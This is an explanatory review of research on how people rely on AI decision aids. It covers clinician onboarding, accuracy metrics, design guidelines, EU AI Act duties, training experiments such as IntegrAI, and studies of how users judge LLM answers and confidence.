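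The experiment can't show how much the disclosure itself helped, because the researchers told every participant that the AI lacked the extra rating. Participants may have agreed with the AI less often simply because the rating gave them better information, whether or not they knew the AI didn't have it. To measure the effect of disclosure, researchers would have to give everyone the rating and tell only half of them that the AI lacked it.

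The harm from showing the reasoning may also be smaller than it looks. Chen and colleagues note that reasoning modestly improved accuracy in the first 20 cases, when following the AI was a good idea. People who started higher had less to gain from the extra rating, so their better early decisions explain some of the two- or three-point difference in gains.

Even with disclosure, people still followed the AI more readily when it showed its reasoning. A doctor may know that the wrist program has no record of where the patient feels pain and still defer to its confident description of the bone's smooth edge. Telling her to check the painful spot herself before looking at the label might help, but this experiment did not test such an instruction. Its participants were also not experienced recruiters and got no feedback on their decisions. People who regularly hire staff might be less likely to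 set aside their own knowledge.

### What therapists made of an F1 score

Other health professionals besides pathologists have found performance measures hard to use. In *Improving Health Professionals' Onboarding with AI and XAI*, Lee, Choo and Thilarajah (2024) interviewed 12 health professionals, most of them therapists, and four students of medicine or health. The researchers showed participants onboarding materials for an AI system that judges how well stroke patients perform exercises. The materials covered the system's purpose, its data, how it worked and how well it performed.

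The system's performance was presented as F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number (twice their product divided by their sum). The system scored 82% for judging the range of a movement, 79% for smoothness and 77% for detecting when a patient made up for a weak arm by moving the shoulder or trunk. Most participants couldn't say what score would be good enough. Those who tried suggested 80% to 90%, though one didn't know whether this was possible. A speech therapist thought that 70% to 80% might be enough for a system that a therapist would check, but wanted at least 95% from one that worked independently.

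Their difficulty was reasonable, because systems that make different kinds of mistakes can have the same F1 score. A system with 90% precision and 70% recall has an F1 score of 79%, and so does one with 70% precision and 90% recall. A therapist using the high-precision system would need to look for faulty movements that it missed, while one using the high-recall system would spend more time dismissing false alarms.

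The explanation of how the system worked did not help participants predict its output very well either. The researchers gave each participant the measurements from one new exercise and asked what the system would conclude about range, smoothness and compensation. The 16 participants got 29 of the 48 answers right (60%), compared with about 50% expected from guessing. Those with more experience of technology did no better. One exercise is too little to judge anyone's understanding, but the result gives no reason to think that explaining how a model learns lets users predict its output.

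Participants wanted a benchmark, such as how often two therapists agree, and results for particular conditions and difficult cases. They also asked about practical benefits, including time saved and better outcomes for patients. Time saved may persuade a clinic to buy the system, but it doesn't help a therapist decide whether to accept the system's conclusion about a particular patient. Agreement between therapists gives users something to compare the system's score with, but a system that does as well as a second therapist on average could still fail on the patients who most need a careful assessment.

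Many participants also wanted a trial period, because they learn to trust colleagues by working with them. A trial would show them real output, but what they learned would depend on the cases they saw. In the cooking-video experiment, students who first saw what the tool did well later made more mistakes with it. A trial with only routine patients could have the same effect.

The same group later tested a more active form of onboarding in *Interactive example-based explanations to improve health professionals’ onboarding with AI* (Lee, Ng and colleagues, 2024), which let health professionals explore similar cases from the system's training data. They made a higher share of right decisions and a lower share of wrong ones than with explanations that only pointed to features of each case while they were deciding. The two conditions differed in both the kind of explanation and its timing, so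 either could have produced the benefit.

### How the published guidelines compare

In its guidebook for designers of AI products, Google's People + AI Research (PAIR) group recommends explaining from the start what a product can and can't do, keeping onboarding short, and introducing features when users need them. The group also proposes a simple message that covers what the product is, how it helps, its main limitations, how it will change, and how users can improve it.

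The pathologists' requests are a reason to be open about limits, and their forgetting is a reason to give information when people are using the system. But the proposed message leaves out the user's own weaknesses, which were central to the rule about grade groups. It would also mislead people about systems that don't learn from their users, such as the wrist program.

Google PAIR also tells designers to explain a product's benefits, not its technology. The therapists did ask about benefits, and neither set of interviews suggests that users need to know how engineers train a neural network. But the pathologists found some technical facts useful, such as who had labelled the data and why the model made mistakes a human wouldn't make. A better rule is to include a technical fact if it would change how someone responds to an output.

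*Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (2019), by Microsoft researchers, lists 18 guidelines, two of which apply when a person first uses a system: make clear what it can do, and make clear how well it can do it. The second is sound advice, but a designer could follow it by showing an F1 score or a single accuracy figure, which can increase reliance without making it more appropriate. The interviews suggest that "how well" should include how performance varies by type of case and how it compares with the user's own. Another guideline is to notify users of changes, which matters whenever an update changes where a system makes errors. Google PAIR similarly recommends "re-boarding" people after a noticeable change and giving reminders to those who use a product only occasionally.

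Both sets of guidelines rest on more evidence about design than about users' reliance on AI. Microsoft's researchers had 49 design practitioners check the guidelines against 20 existing products, which tested whether the advice was clear and relevant. Google PAIR draws partly on dozens of the company's own user studies but keeps their details private, so outsiders can't check how well those studies support each recommendation.

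### Legal duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, turns some of this advice into law for "high-risk" systems, which include tools for screening job applicants and many medical devices. Article 13 requires the provider, usually the developer, to supply instructions for use. These must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy and the metrics used to measure it, and known circumstances that could create risks. Where appropriate, they must also describe the data the system needs and how well it performs for particular groups of people. The wrist program's weakness on children would probably belong in these instructions.

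Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, override it and stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 adds duties for organizations that use such systems. A hospital, for example, would have to follow the system's instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

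These rules cover much of what the pathologists asked for, but they don't ensure that the information is usable. The instructions go to the hospital, and a doctor might never read them. A provider could also report accuracy using the same measures that pathologists and therapists couldn't apply, since Article 13 doesn't expressly require a comparison with the user's own accuracy or a rule for handling disagreements.

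Most of these duties do not apply yet. Amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. The 2024 Act placed many medical devices in the second group.

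The Act's rule on AI literacy, Article 4, took effect much earlier, on 2 February 2025, and was not limited to high-risk systems. It required providers and organizations using AI to take measures to give their staff a sufficient understanding of it, taking account of the staff's knowledge and training and the setting in which they would use it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing this with a duty on itself and national governments to encourage such measures. Employers should check the amended wording of Article 4 before relying on the 2024 text. Even under that text, a doctor could take a general course on AI and still not know where the program she uses fails.

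## Can training teach people where an AI system fails?

Training on a particular AI system can be more specific than a general course. Trainers can explain how the system works, which gives users a structural model. They can also have users practise on cases that show when to rely on it, which gives them a functional model. Both kinds of training have had some success, but many people learn the wrong lesson, and some who learn the right one don't follow it.

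### Teaching how a system works

Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012), in *Tell Me More?*, built an internet radio service called AuPair and taught about half its users how it chose songs. Users started a station by naming an artist and could then steer it by rating songs, saying what was wrong with one (too mellow, for instance), or telling it to prefer or avoid certain kinds of music. Sixty-two people, only one of whom knew any computer science, had access to AuPair for five days.

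Everyone had a 15-minute lesson on how to operate AuPair. Thirty people, chosen at random, then spent another 15 minutes learning how it worked. For example, everyone learned that AuPair looked for similar artists, but only these 30 learned that it compared the words people use to describe each artist and gave distinctive words more weight. Knowing this helps a user steer a station, because an unusual word such as "Merseybeat" works better than a common one such as "oldies".

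The researchers tested understanding with six multiple-choice questions about how to get a station to do something, such as play more artists like the Beatles. Right answers earned up to four points and wrong ones lost up to four, depending on how confident the person was. People who had taken the extra lesson scored higher right after it and again five days later. Neither group's average changed significantly over those five days, so using AuPair taught people little about how it worked.

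Five days of use made people who had not taken the extra lesson more confident that they understood AuPair. Their confidence rose from 4.5 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale, while that of people who had taken the lesson fell from 5.6 to 5.3. The two groups ended up about equally confident, although the group without the lesson still understood AuPair less well. If a hospital asks its doctors after a week of use whether they feel they understand a program, it could therefore get the same answer from those who do and those who don't.

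Better understanding did not clearly make people happier with the music. The two groups' satisfaction did not differ significantly (p = 0.129). People whose test scores improved most during the five days were more likely to think that adjusting AuPair had been worth the effort, but improvement accounted for only about 7% of the variation in that opinion. The link between improvement and satisfaction was weaker (p = 0.053). These improvements came after the tutorial, so they are not evidence of the tutorial's effect. People who liked AuPair may have explored it more and so learned more.

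The extra lesson may have made people more confident with computers in general. This confidence rose for 22 of the 30 people who took it and 16 of the 32 who did not. Kulesza and colleagues call the result significant because 22 is well above the 15 expected by chance. Comparing the two groups directly is the fairer test, and it gives a p-value of about 0.06.

The extra lesson probably worked well because it covered what users could do. The researchers went through every control in AuPair and explained how the system would respond to each one. The therapists who read about an AI system for judging stroke exercises got a more general explanation, and they could barely predict the system's output.

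But AuPair's users did not have to catch its mistakes. Listeners know at once when they dislike a song, and no one else can say they are wrong. A doctor who reads "no fracture" can't tell right away whether the system is wrong. The study shows that people can learn how a system works in 15 minutes and remember it for five days, but it doesn't show that this knowledge would help them decide when to override the system.

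### Learning from examples

Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, tried to teach people when to rely on an AI system. They assumed that people make this decision by recalling similar cases, and fall back on their existing habits when nothing similar comes to mind. Under this assumption, a good teaching example resembles many cases the user would otherwise handle badly. Their algorithm repeatedly picks the example that should prevent the most remaining errors.

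Mozannar and colleagues' method chooses examples one at a time, which can miss a better combination. They proved that it still prevents at least 63% (1 − 1/e) of the errors that the best possible set of examples would prevent. The proof assumes that users never extend a lesson to a case that calls for the opposite decision, but learners in the researchers' own experiment often did.

In each lesson, the user answered a question or left it to the AI, then saw the correct answer and the AI's answer. Next, she saw two examples, one just inside the group of similar cases and one just outside it, along with words typical of the group. Finally, she wrote a rule in her own words, such as "AI is good at soccer".

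In the experiment, 150 crowd workers answered questions about Wikipedia passages. The researchers made the task harder by removing a sentence from each passage. They also simulated the AI, making it always right on some of 11 topics and always wrong on the others, so they knew exactly what the correct rules were.

Fifty workers took nine lessons and then answered 15 test questions. The AI was right on seven of them. For each question, workers either answered themselves or pressed a button to let the AI answer. They could not see the AI's answer, so they had to use what they had learned about it. Another 50 workers had no lessons but could see the AI's answer before deciding.

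The remaining 50 workers learned from examples chosen with LIME, a tool that highlights the words that most influenced a prediction. They wrote lessons too, but saw no contrasting examples. Lai, Liu and Tan had used LIME to choose examples for tutorials in 2020. Mozannar and colleagues object that this approach ignores the user's own strengths and does little more than display the examples.

The scores in the table measure how closely the words of each answer matched the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 100.

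| | Nine lessons | LIME examples | No lessons, AI's answers visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 58.2 | 52.9 | 57.6 |
| Score when workers answered themselves | 67.6 | 56.9 | 57.6 |
| Score when they let the AI answer | 50.7 | 48.1 | 57.8 |
| Share of questions left to the AI | 55% | 45% | 49% |

The nine lessons worked better than the LIME examples, which suggests that contrasting cases and descriptions of the group help people learn. Workers who took the lessons did about as well overall as those who could see the AI's answers. Mozannar told MIT News that these workers could therefore simulate the AI's answer as well as if they had seen it.

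The third row of the table makes this doubtful. The AI was right on 7 of the 15 questions, so workers who chose at random when to let it answer would have scored about 47% on the questions they left to it. Workers who had taken the lessons scored 50.7% (±4.7), so they may have learned almost nothing about when to let the AI answer. Their high score on the questions they answered themselves could mean that they kept the ones they found easy.

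The workers who could see the AI's answers are a poor comparison group, because they may have pressed the button to save typing whenever they agreed with the AI. Pressing it on easy questions would have raised their score with the AI and lowered their score without it. The experiment also had no group that lacked both the lessons and the AI's answers, so it can't show how much the lessons helped compared with no training.

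### Knowing the rule and not following it

After the lessons, 25 of the 50 workers wrote rules that identified the right topics. Fourteen wrote rules that were too broad, too narrow, or about the type of question instead of its topic. One overly broad rule was that the AI was good at "people", when it was good only at musicians. The other 11 wrote something irrelevant. After the LIME examples, only 14 of 50 workers identified the right topics.

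Workers who wrote accurate rules scored 62.8 overall, compared with 53.5 for the rest. But they may have scored higher because they read everything more carefully, including the test passages. The same caveat applies to the pathologists who remembered the rule about cancer grades.

Even workers with accurate rules seldom followed them well. They scored 53.4 on the questions they left to the AI, not much better than if they had chosen those questions at random. A worker who scored 60 on the questions she answered herself and left exactly the right seven to the AI would score about 79 overall ((7 × 100 + 8 × 60) ÷ 15), far above the 62.8 that these workers achieved.

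Forgetting can't explain the difference, because each worker's rules stayed on the screen during the test. Some workers may not have recognized which topic a passage belonged to, and the lessons left out two of the 11 topics. Others may have judged each question by how hard it looked and ignored what they knew about the AI. Mozannar told Zewe that the team did not know why people failed to follow their own rules.

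Learning where this AI failed was probably easier than it would be with a real system, because its error boundary was simple and it never failed on a topic it was good at. Mozannar and colleagues chose a simulated AI partly because the real question-answering model they examined had only a few small areas of error.

### How IntegrAI finds rules to teach

Half the workers could not write the right rule, so the next step was to write it for them. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* presents IntegrAI, a method that finds groups of cases people handle badly and has an LLM describe them. Two of its developers, Mozannar and Sontag, had also worked on the earlier lessons.

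The method represents a user's choice in each case with an *integration function*, R(x, a), where x is the case and a is the AI's advice. It has three possible values:

- R = 0: ignore the AI and give one's own answer.
- R = 1: use the AI's answer as it is.
- R = 2: combine the AI's advice with one's own judgment.

The researchers studied only the first two. People already have an integration function before any training, which the researchers call R₀. It consists of their existing habits, good or bad. A new rule is worth teaching if it would prevent errors that those habits cause, and the researchers measure this as a gain:

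G(N, R, R₀) = sum over all cases in N of (error under R₀ − error under R).

N is a group of similar cases, called a region. In a yes-or-no task, the error is 1 if the final answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, so the gain is the number of wrong answers the new rule would prevent.

In the wrist example, the doctor is right on 30 of 40 children's X-rays and the program is right on 20. The best rule for these images is to ignore the program, which leaves her with ten errors. How much she gains by learning this rule depends on how she uses the program now.

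| Her habit with children's images | Errors now | Errors with the rule | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every label | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Accepts half the labels, at random | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Ignores every label | 10 | 10 | 0 |

A doctor who already ignores the program on children gains nothing from the rule, even though it still applies to her. IntegrAI would include the rule only if doctors were getting those cases wrong, whereas a list of the program's weaknesses would include it either way.

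IntegrAI has four steps:

1. **Record what people do.** People answer some cases alone and others with the AI but no training. The first set shows how accurate they are and the second shows when they already rely on the AI.
2. **Find regions with a large gain.** The algorithm turns each case into a list of numbers, so that similar cases lie close together. It then looks for a centre and a radius that enclose cases where a change of habit would prevent many errors. A region must be neither too small nor too large, and most of its cases should call for the same decision. After finding one region, the algorithm assumes that users have learned its rule and looks for the next.
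3. **Describe each region in words.** An LLM reads short descriptions of some cases inside the region and some outside, and summarizes what sets the first group apart. The algorithm then searches for counterexamples, meaning an outside case that fits the summary well and an inside case that fits it badly. The LLM sees these too and writes a better summary.
4. **Teach the rules.** For each region, the user answers a typical case and learns whether she and the AI were right. She then sees the description, the recommended decision, a gallery of similar cases, and how accurate people and the AI are on them. At the end she repeats any lesson in which she answered wrongly.

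One region of road images shows why the counterexamples matter. The LLM first described the region as highways at night in various weather conditions. The search then found a similar image outside the region, of a city street full of cars at night. After further rounds, the LLM added that the highways were uncongested. The captions had not stated this because they mentioned only the cars that were present.

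Before the lessons, users also see a *human-AI card*, which lists the AI's inputs, outputs, training data and objective, the average accuracy of the AI and of people, and the AI's accuracy on particular kinds of case. The card covers much of what the pathologists in *Hello AI* asked for, and the researchers consider this information the minimum people should know before working with an AI system.

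### What happened when people took the lessons

The researchers tested IntegrAI on two tasks, with about 50 crowd workers in each condition. In the first task, people looked at blurred photographs taken from cars and said whether each contained a traffic light. An image-recognition model gave its answer and confidence, and drew a box around any light it detected. In the second, people answered multiple-choice exam questions with the help of GPT-3.5, an LLM from 2022, which gave an answer and a one-sentence explanation.

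Some participants took the lessons. Others saw a recommendation beside the AI's answer during the test on whether to use it, and some had both. In the traffic light task, another group took simpler lessons on cases selected by an earlier method, with practice and feedback but no descriptions of regions.

| Correct answers | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
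| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| With lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| With recommendations only | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| With lessons and recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| With simpler lessons | 80.4% | Not tested |

For traffic lights, the lessons raised accuracy by 5.4 percentage points over using the AI without them (the paper's introduction gives 5.2). This was the only condition with a statistically significant improvement (p = 0.042 after adjusting for multiple comparisons). People who took the lessons also answered faster, in 5.9 seconds per image instead of 7.8, and did better than either people or the AI alone.

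It is less clear that the rules caused the improvement. The simpler lessons also seemed to help, and the gap of about two points between the two kinds of lesson could easily be due to chance with groups of this size. Much of the improvement may have come from practice with feedback.

The rules were also vague. One of the ten regions consisted of outdoor scenes by day or night with several cars, traffic lights and traffic signs. That description fits a large share of road photographs and mentions what users were trying to detect. In a separate test, the researchers planted known regions in the road images to see whether the algorithm could recover them. It scored 0.02, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The galleries may have taught people something that the descriptions did not, but the study can't separate their effects.

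The human-AI card had a similar flaw. According to the card, the AI was right on 90% of images with more than five traffic lights, 62% of those with one to four, and 86% of those with none, but a user who could count the lights would not need the AI. The card also gave people's average accuracy as 72%, although participants working alone in this study were right 78.5% of the time, about as often as the AI. Someone who believed the card would have trusted the AI's answers too much. All the groups that used the AI saw the card, so it doesn't explain why the lessons helped, but it shows how easily a plausible figure can mislead a particular set of users.

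IntegrAI also depends on good data about what people do. The researchers had data on people's answers and habits for only about 400 road images, and used a statistical model to estimate how people would have responded to the rest. A hospital could collect similar data from its own doctors' readings, but if few of them had used a program, IntegrAI would have little to learn from.

### Why the lessons failed with GPT-3.5

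The lessons had no effect when participants answered exam questions. The researchers suggest that participants had little reason to overrule GPT-3.5 because it was about 20 percentage points more accurate than they were. They add that its explanations sometimes included statements that a question was unclear or lacked information, so participants had a warning even without training.

Both reasons are plausible, but the study did not test either. To test the second, researchers could hide the AI's explanations from a random half of participants. If the lessons then helped that half, the explanations had probably been giving participants the same help as the lessons.

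The first explanation needs some care, because people may still have something to add even when they are much less accurate than GPT-3.5. If their errors and GPT-3.5's were independent, at least one of them would have been right on about 87% of the questions. But most of the lessons were about whole subjects, such as marketing or sociology. If GPT-3.5 was better than people in nearly every subject, the best rule for each would be to use its answer, and such rules couldn't help people identify which individual answers to reject.

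Showing recommendations without lessons may have done harm. Accuracy was about five points lower than when people saw only the AI's output beside the question, and they took six seconds longer per question. The researchers call the drop in accuracy weakly significant, but the p-value was 0.10 after adjustment for the number of comparisons, so the drop may be due to chance. On traffic lights, accuracy was slightly higher with recommendations without lessons, but that difference was not significant either. The results are a reason to test such messages before using them, but they don't establish that the messages make people perform worse.

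Some of these findings are also out of date. Newer LLMs make fewer mistakes on exam questions than GPT-3.5 did, so a lesson based on GPT-3.5's weakness in elementary mathematics would mislead someone using a current model. It may still hold true that a rule about broad types of case helps people little when the better choice is nearly always the same.

### Describing failures when they matter

After training, people have to remember an AI system's weaknesses until they need to know about them. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tried telling people at the moment of decision instead. They used behaviour descriptions, which are short statements of how an AI system performs on one type of case, without an explanation of why. For example, a description might be that a spam filter wrongly flags 53% of marketing emails.

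The experiment had 225 participants and three tasks: spotting fake reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. For each task, 25 people worked alone, 25 had an AI that they were told was 90% accurate, and 25 had the same AI with descriptions of its behaviour. Everyone judged 30 cases. Ten of these belonged to two types on which the AI did much worse than usual, and the descriptions appeared only with those ten.

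The descriptions could improve accuracy in two ways. People corrected the AI more often on cases that came with a description, and they tended to rely on it more on the other cases, where it was usually right. They may have taken the absence of a warning as reassurance. This extra reliance could be dangerous, because a system may have weaknesses that its developers have not found, and users might check those cases least.

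The descriptions added nothing when people could already see that the AI was wrong, and they helped little when people couldn't work out the right answer themselves. For example, learning that the AI confuses two species of bird is of little use to someone who can't tell them apart. The descriptions had no significant effect on how much people said they trusted the AI or how helpful they found it, so a survey would not have shown the change in their decisions.

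Cabrera and colleagues recommend that descriptions be simple, cover common or serious failures, and help users decide both whether to override the AI and what to do instead. "Less accurate on children" helps a doctor decide only whether to override the AI, while "often mistakes growth plates for fractures in children" would also tell the doctor what to look for.

The experiment shows that people can use such statements, but they would probably gain less from them in ordinary work. A third of the cases came from the AI's weak areas, and a system that is right 90% of the time overall may meet such cases far less often. IntegrAI's developers also point out that Cabrera and colleagues used simulated AI systems with descriptions written to match, whereas IntegrAI had to discover real failures and describe them automatically. That difference could explain why a short message beside the AI's output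 looked more useful in one study than in the other.

Descriptions of a model's weaknesses are useful until developers can fix them. Cabrera and colleagues argue that modern models are hard to repair in one place, because correcting one type of error can cause others. A repair may also need large amounts of new data that are expensive or difficult to find. Developers can revise the descriptions when an update changes where the model fails.

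### Doctors trained to evaluate LLMs

Many employers offer general training in AI instead of lessons about one system's failures. A trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025 was designed to measure how far doctors who had taken such a general course would follow wrong advice from OpenAI's LLM GPT-4o. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) is the trial's protocol, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results.

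All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training that covered what LLMs can do, how to phrase requests and how to evaluate the output critically. They then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations as well as their usual sources. For a randomly chosen half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

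| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Correct leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These averages include the three cases with sound advice. If all the harm came from the other three, the wrong recommendations lowered reasoning scores on those cases by about 28 points. As in Dratsch and colleagues' mammography experiment, part of the difference is help the doctors missed out on, not harm. Each group had only 22 doctors, so the exact size of the effect is also uncertain.

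*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* concludes that wrong advice causes automation bias even in doctors trained to use AI. That conclusion is fair, but it doesn't show that the training failed, because the study had no untrained doctors for comparison. Without training, the same wrong advice might have reduced doctors' performance by much more, or by no more at all. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial of 60 doctors that began in December 2024, also enrolled only trained doctors, so it can't isolate the effect of training either.

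To find out what the course does, researchers would have to randomize both when doctors take it and what advice they get. Half the doctors would take the course before the test and half afterwards, and within each half, some would get wrong advice and others correct advice. If wrong advice lowers untrained doctors' scores by 25 points and trained doctors' scores by 14, the course protects them. The test also needs doctors who get correct advice, because a course that only made people suspicious would reduce the harm from wrong advice but also make them reject correct advice.

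Such a course can be expected to give limited protection, because a doctor can learn from it that LLMs make convincing mistakes but not which three of six recommendations are wrong. She has to check each one against what she knows, and with 75 minutes for six cases, she has about 12 minutes for each. The researchers had also inserted the errors themselves, so the errors followed no natural pattern that she could have learned from a lesson on GPT-4o's weaknesses.

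### When training helps

Whether a lesson improves decisions depends on how often users meet the type of case it covers, how often they act on it, and how much better they are than the AI on those cases:

extra correct answers = cases of that type × share on which the user changes her decision × (her accuracy − the AI's accuracy).

A doctor who has been accepting every label from the wrist program gets ten more of the 40 children's images right if she always acts on the lesson, and five more if she acts on it half the time, as the workers who ignored their own rules might. A junior colleague who, like the program, is right on only half of children's images gains nothing, however well he learns the lesson, and needs to learn to read children's wrists or to know whom to ask.

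This condition fits the results fairly well. The lessons helped with traffic lights, where people and the AI were about equally accurate and could correct each other, but not with exam questions, where people who overruled the AI usually gave up a better answer. The benefit of behaviour descriptions depended on whether people could correct the error once they knew about it.

A lesson that is too broad can cancel its own benefit. On adults' images, the program is right 95% of the time and the doctor 75%, so each time she overrides it without a good reason, she loses a fifth of a correct answer on average. If she applies the lesson to half the children's images but also becomes wary of the program in general and overrides it on 25 of 60 adults' images, she would lose all five of the answers she had gained. This is a real risk, since 14 of the 50 workers in the exemplar study wrote rules that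 did not fit the AI's errors.

Training also works better when users can recognize the relevant cases. A doctor can see from a patient's record that he is nine years old, but she can't easily tell whether an image belongs to a group that an algorithm identified numerically, unless someone can describe that group by features she would notice. A hospital might therefore do better to teach two or three plain rules that cover most of the avoidable errors than ten that cover slightly more.

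The hospital can check what the doctor has learned before she uses the program with patients. After a few practice cases with feedback, she could write down her rule and then read new X-rays from adults and children. If she still accepts the program's labels for children, she needs more practice. If she now overrides correct labels for adults, her rule is too broad, and the trainer can show her adult X-rays that the program got right and she got wrong.

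## What is different about chatbots and AI agents?

A hospital can check what its doctors know about the wrist program because the program does one job and gives one of two answers. If the hospital also gives them a chatbot built on an LLM, a doctor might ask it to summarize a referral letter, translate a leaflet, calculate a dose or list the causes of a rare symptom. No trainer could prepare practice cases for every request, and seeing the chatbot summarize a letter well gives a doctor little evidence that it will get a dose right.

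### Why an LLM is harder to learn than a classifier

In *Designing AI Systems for Mental Model Development*, Hoefer names three features of LLM-based systems that make them hard to learn: their output is uncertain, people use them in ordinary language, and they change.

The wrist program gives the same label each time it reads the same image. An LLM usually chooses each word partly at random from the likely ones, so it can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. If it gets a certain dose right 80% of the time, a doctor who asks three times has about a 51% chance of seeing only correct answers. She may then conclude that it always gets this dose right.

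Chatting in ordinary language encourages people to think of software as a person. They also lose a clue that an answer may be wrong, because people who are out of their depth often hesitate or write clumsily, but an LLM can produce a wrong answer as fluently as a right one.

Hoefer studied 18 people using TellTime, a calendar with an LLM that turns a spoken account of someone's day into events. It could usually handle long, rambling accounts, but some participants gave it one short statement at a time. One, who had used Zoom's automatic transcripts, assumed they needed to "speak like a computer". The computer science students were the most cautious, while people with less experience of technology talked to the calendar as they would to a friend. The study is too small to show how common either habit is. But it reveals that people can use a system and still ask too little of it, which is a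 kind of disuse that counting accepted and rejected answers would miss.

A company can also replace the LLM behind a chatbot without changing its name or appearance. As the assembly-line experiment showed, users can make costly mistakes when an update changes which cases a system gets wrong. They can also miss improvements. Hoefer cites research in which people learned that assistants such as Siri and Alexa could do little, and then did not try more difficult requests after the assistants improved.

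### What people infer from one answer

Nobody can test an LLM on everything, so people see how it does on a few questions and guess how it will do on others. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied these guesses in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* They argue that the best LLM for a person depends partly on how well she can guess where it will succeed, because her guesses determine what she uses it for.

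They give the example of two models that can both do arithmetic. The second can also do multivariable calculus, but not the single-variable calculus that students learn first. The table adds invented numbers.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (100 questions) | 100 right | 100 right |
| Single-variable calculus (100) | 0 right | 0 right |
| Multivariable calculus (100) | 0 right | 100 right |
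| What the user gives it | Arithmetic only | All three |
| Result | 100 right, 0 wrong | 200 right, 100 wrong |

Model 2 is at least as good on every question. But its user reasonably assumes that a model that can do the harder calculus can also do the easier kind. She gets 100 more right answers and 100 more wrong ones, so she is worse off with Model 2 if a wrong answer harms her more than a right one helps.

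Vafa and colleagues ran an online survey to find out how people generalize. Participants estimated how likely an LLM was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and then revised their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgments, using questions from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics, literature and reasoning puzzles.

For most random pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. When they did, a small language model trained on the judgments could predict many of the changes. It predicted that people would revise their estimate 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. In one example, an LLM's wrong answer to an easy question about colour made people more likely to change their estimate for a hard chemistry question, but a right answer made little difference.

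This is a sensible way to judge a person, but tasks may not rank in the same order of difficulty for an LLM. Llama 2, a model from 2023, correctly tracked football players swapping positions in one puzzle, which raised people's confidence that it could solve another. It then failed on a puzzle with almost the same wording.

Vafa and colleagues then compared people's predicted expectations with the answers of eight LLMs. They repeated the comparison for users who would need to be 50%, 90%, 95% or 99% sure of an answer before using the LLM. A higher score means expectations matched performance better.

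| Certainty the user needs | Alpaca (a small model) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.528 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.397 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.386 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.382 | 0.379 |

Of the eight models, GPT-4 scored best at 50% and worst at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that more capable models can do worse when mistakes have serious consequences, because people trust them too much.

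The scores support a weaker claim. GPT-4 still led at 90%, and at 99% it trailed Alpaca by only 0.013. At 99%, a wrong answer counts 99 times as much as a right one, so the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubted the model on the questions it got wrong. The number of wrong answers hardly matters, because each score is a share of the maximum possible for that model. A model that gets 600 of 1,000 questions wrong could score the same as one that gets 200 wrong, even though it would mislead its users far more often.

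The scores show that GPT-4's errors were no easier to anticipate than those of a much weaker model. For each model, people would have put the chance of a correct answer at a little over 60% on the questions it got wrong. These figures are predictions about people who have seen a single answer from an unnamed LLM. Someone who has used a chatbot for months may anticipate its errors better, and newer LLMs make different errors.

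### The gap between an LLM's confidence and its users'

Users might not need to guess where an LLM fails if they could tell how reliable each answer was. When an LLM answers a multiple-choice question, it calculates a probability for each option. These probabilities are a fair guide to whether its choice is right, but users normally see only the text of the answer.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well people can tell an LLM's correct answers from its incorrect ones. In their first experiment, 122 people each read an LLM's answers to 40 questions, with its usual explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. The researchers calculated the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer got a higher rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect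 judgment would give 1.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| The LLM's own probabilities | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| People reading its explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

People could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, although the LLMs' own probabilities separated them fairly well. People also overestimated the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 on the multiple-choice questions. Some of that overconfidence may come from the choice of questions. The researchers deliberately included many that the LLMs were unsure about, so GPT-3.5 got only 55% of the questions right and PaLM 2 got 50%. Participants who expected the LLMs to be as accurate as in ordinary use would have looked overconfident. The choice of questions doesn't so easily explain why people were worse than the LLMs at telling right answers from wrong ones, since both were rating the same answers.

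A second experiment, with 179 people, varied the length of the explanations. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the LLM, and the short ones 24 to 34. Some answers came with no explanation, only a statement of how sure the LLM was. People became more confident as the text got longer, but they got no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none). A company that makes its chatbot more talkative could therefore increase reliance on it without making it more accurate.

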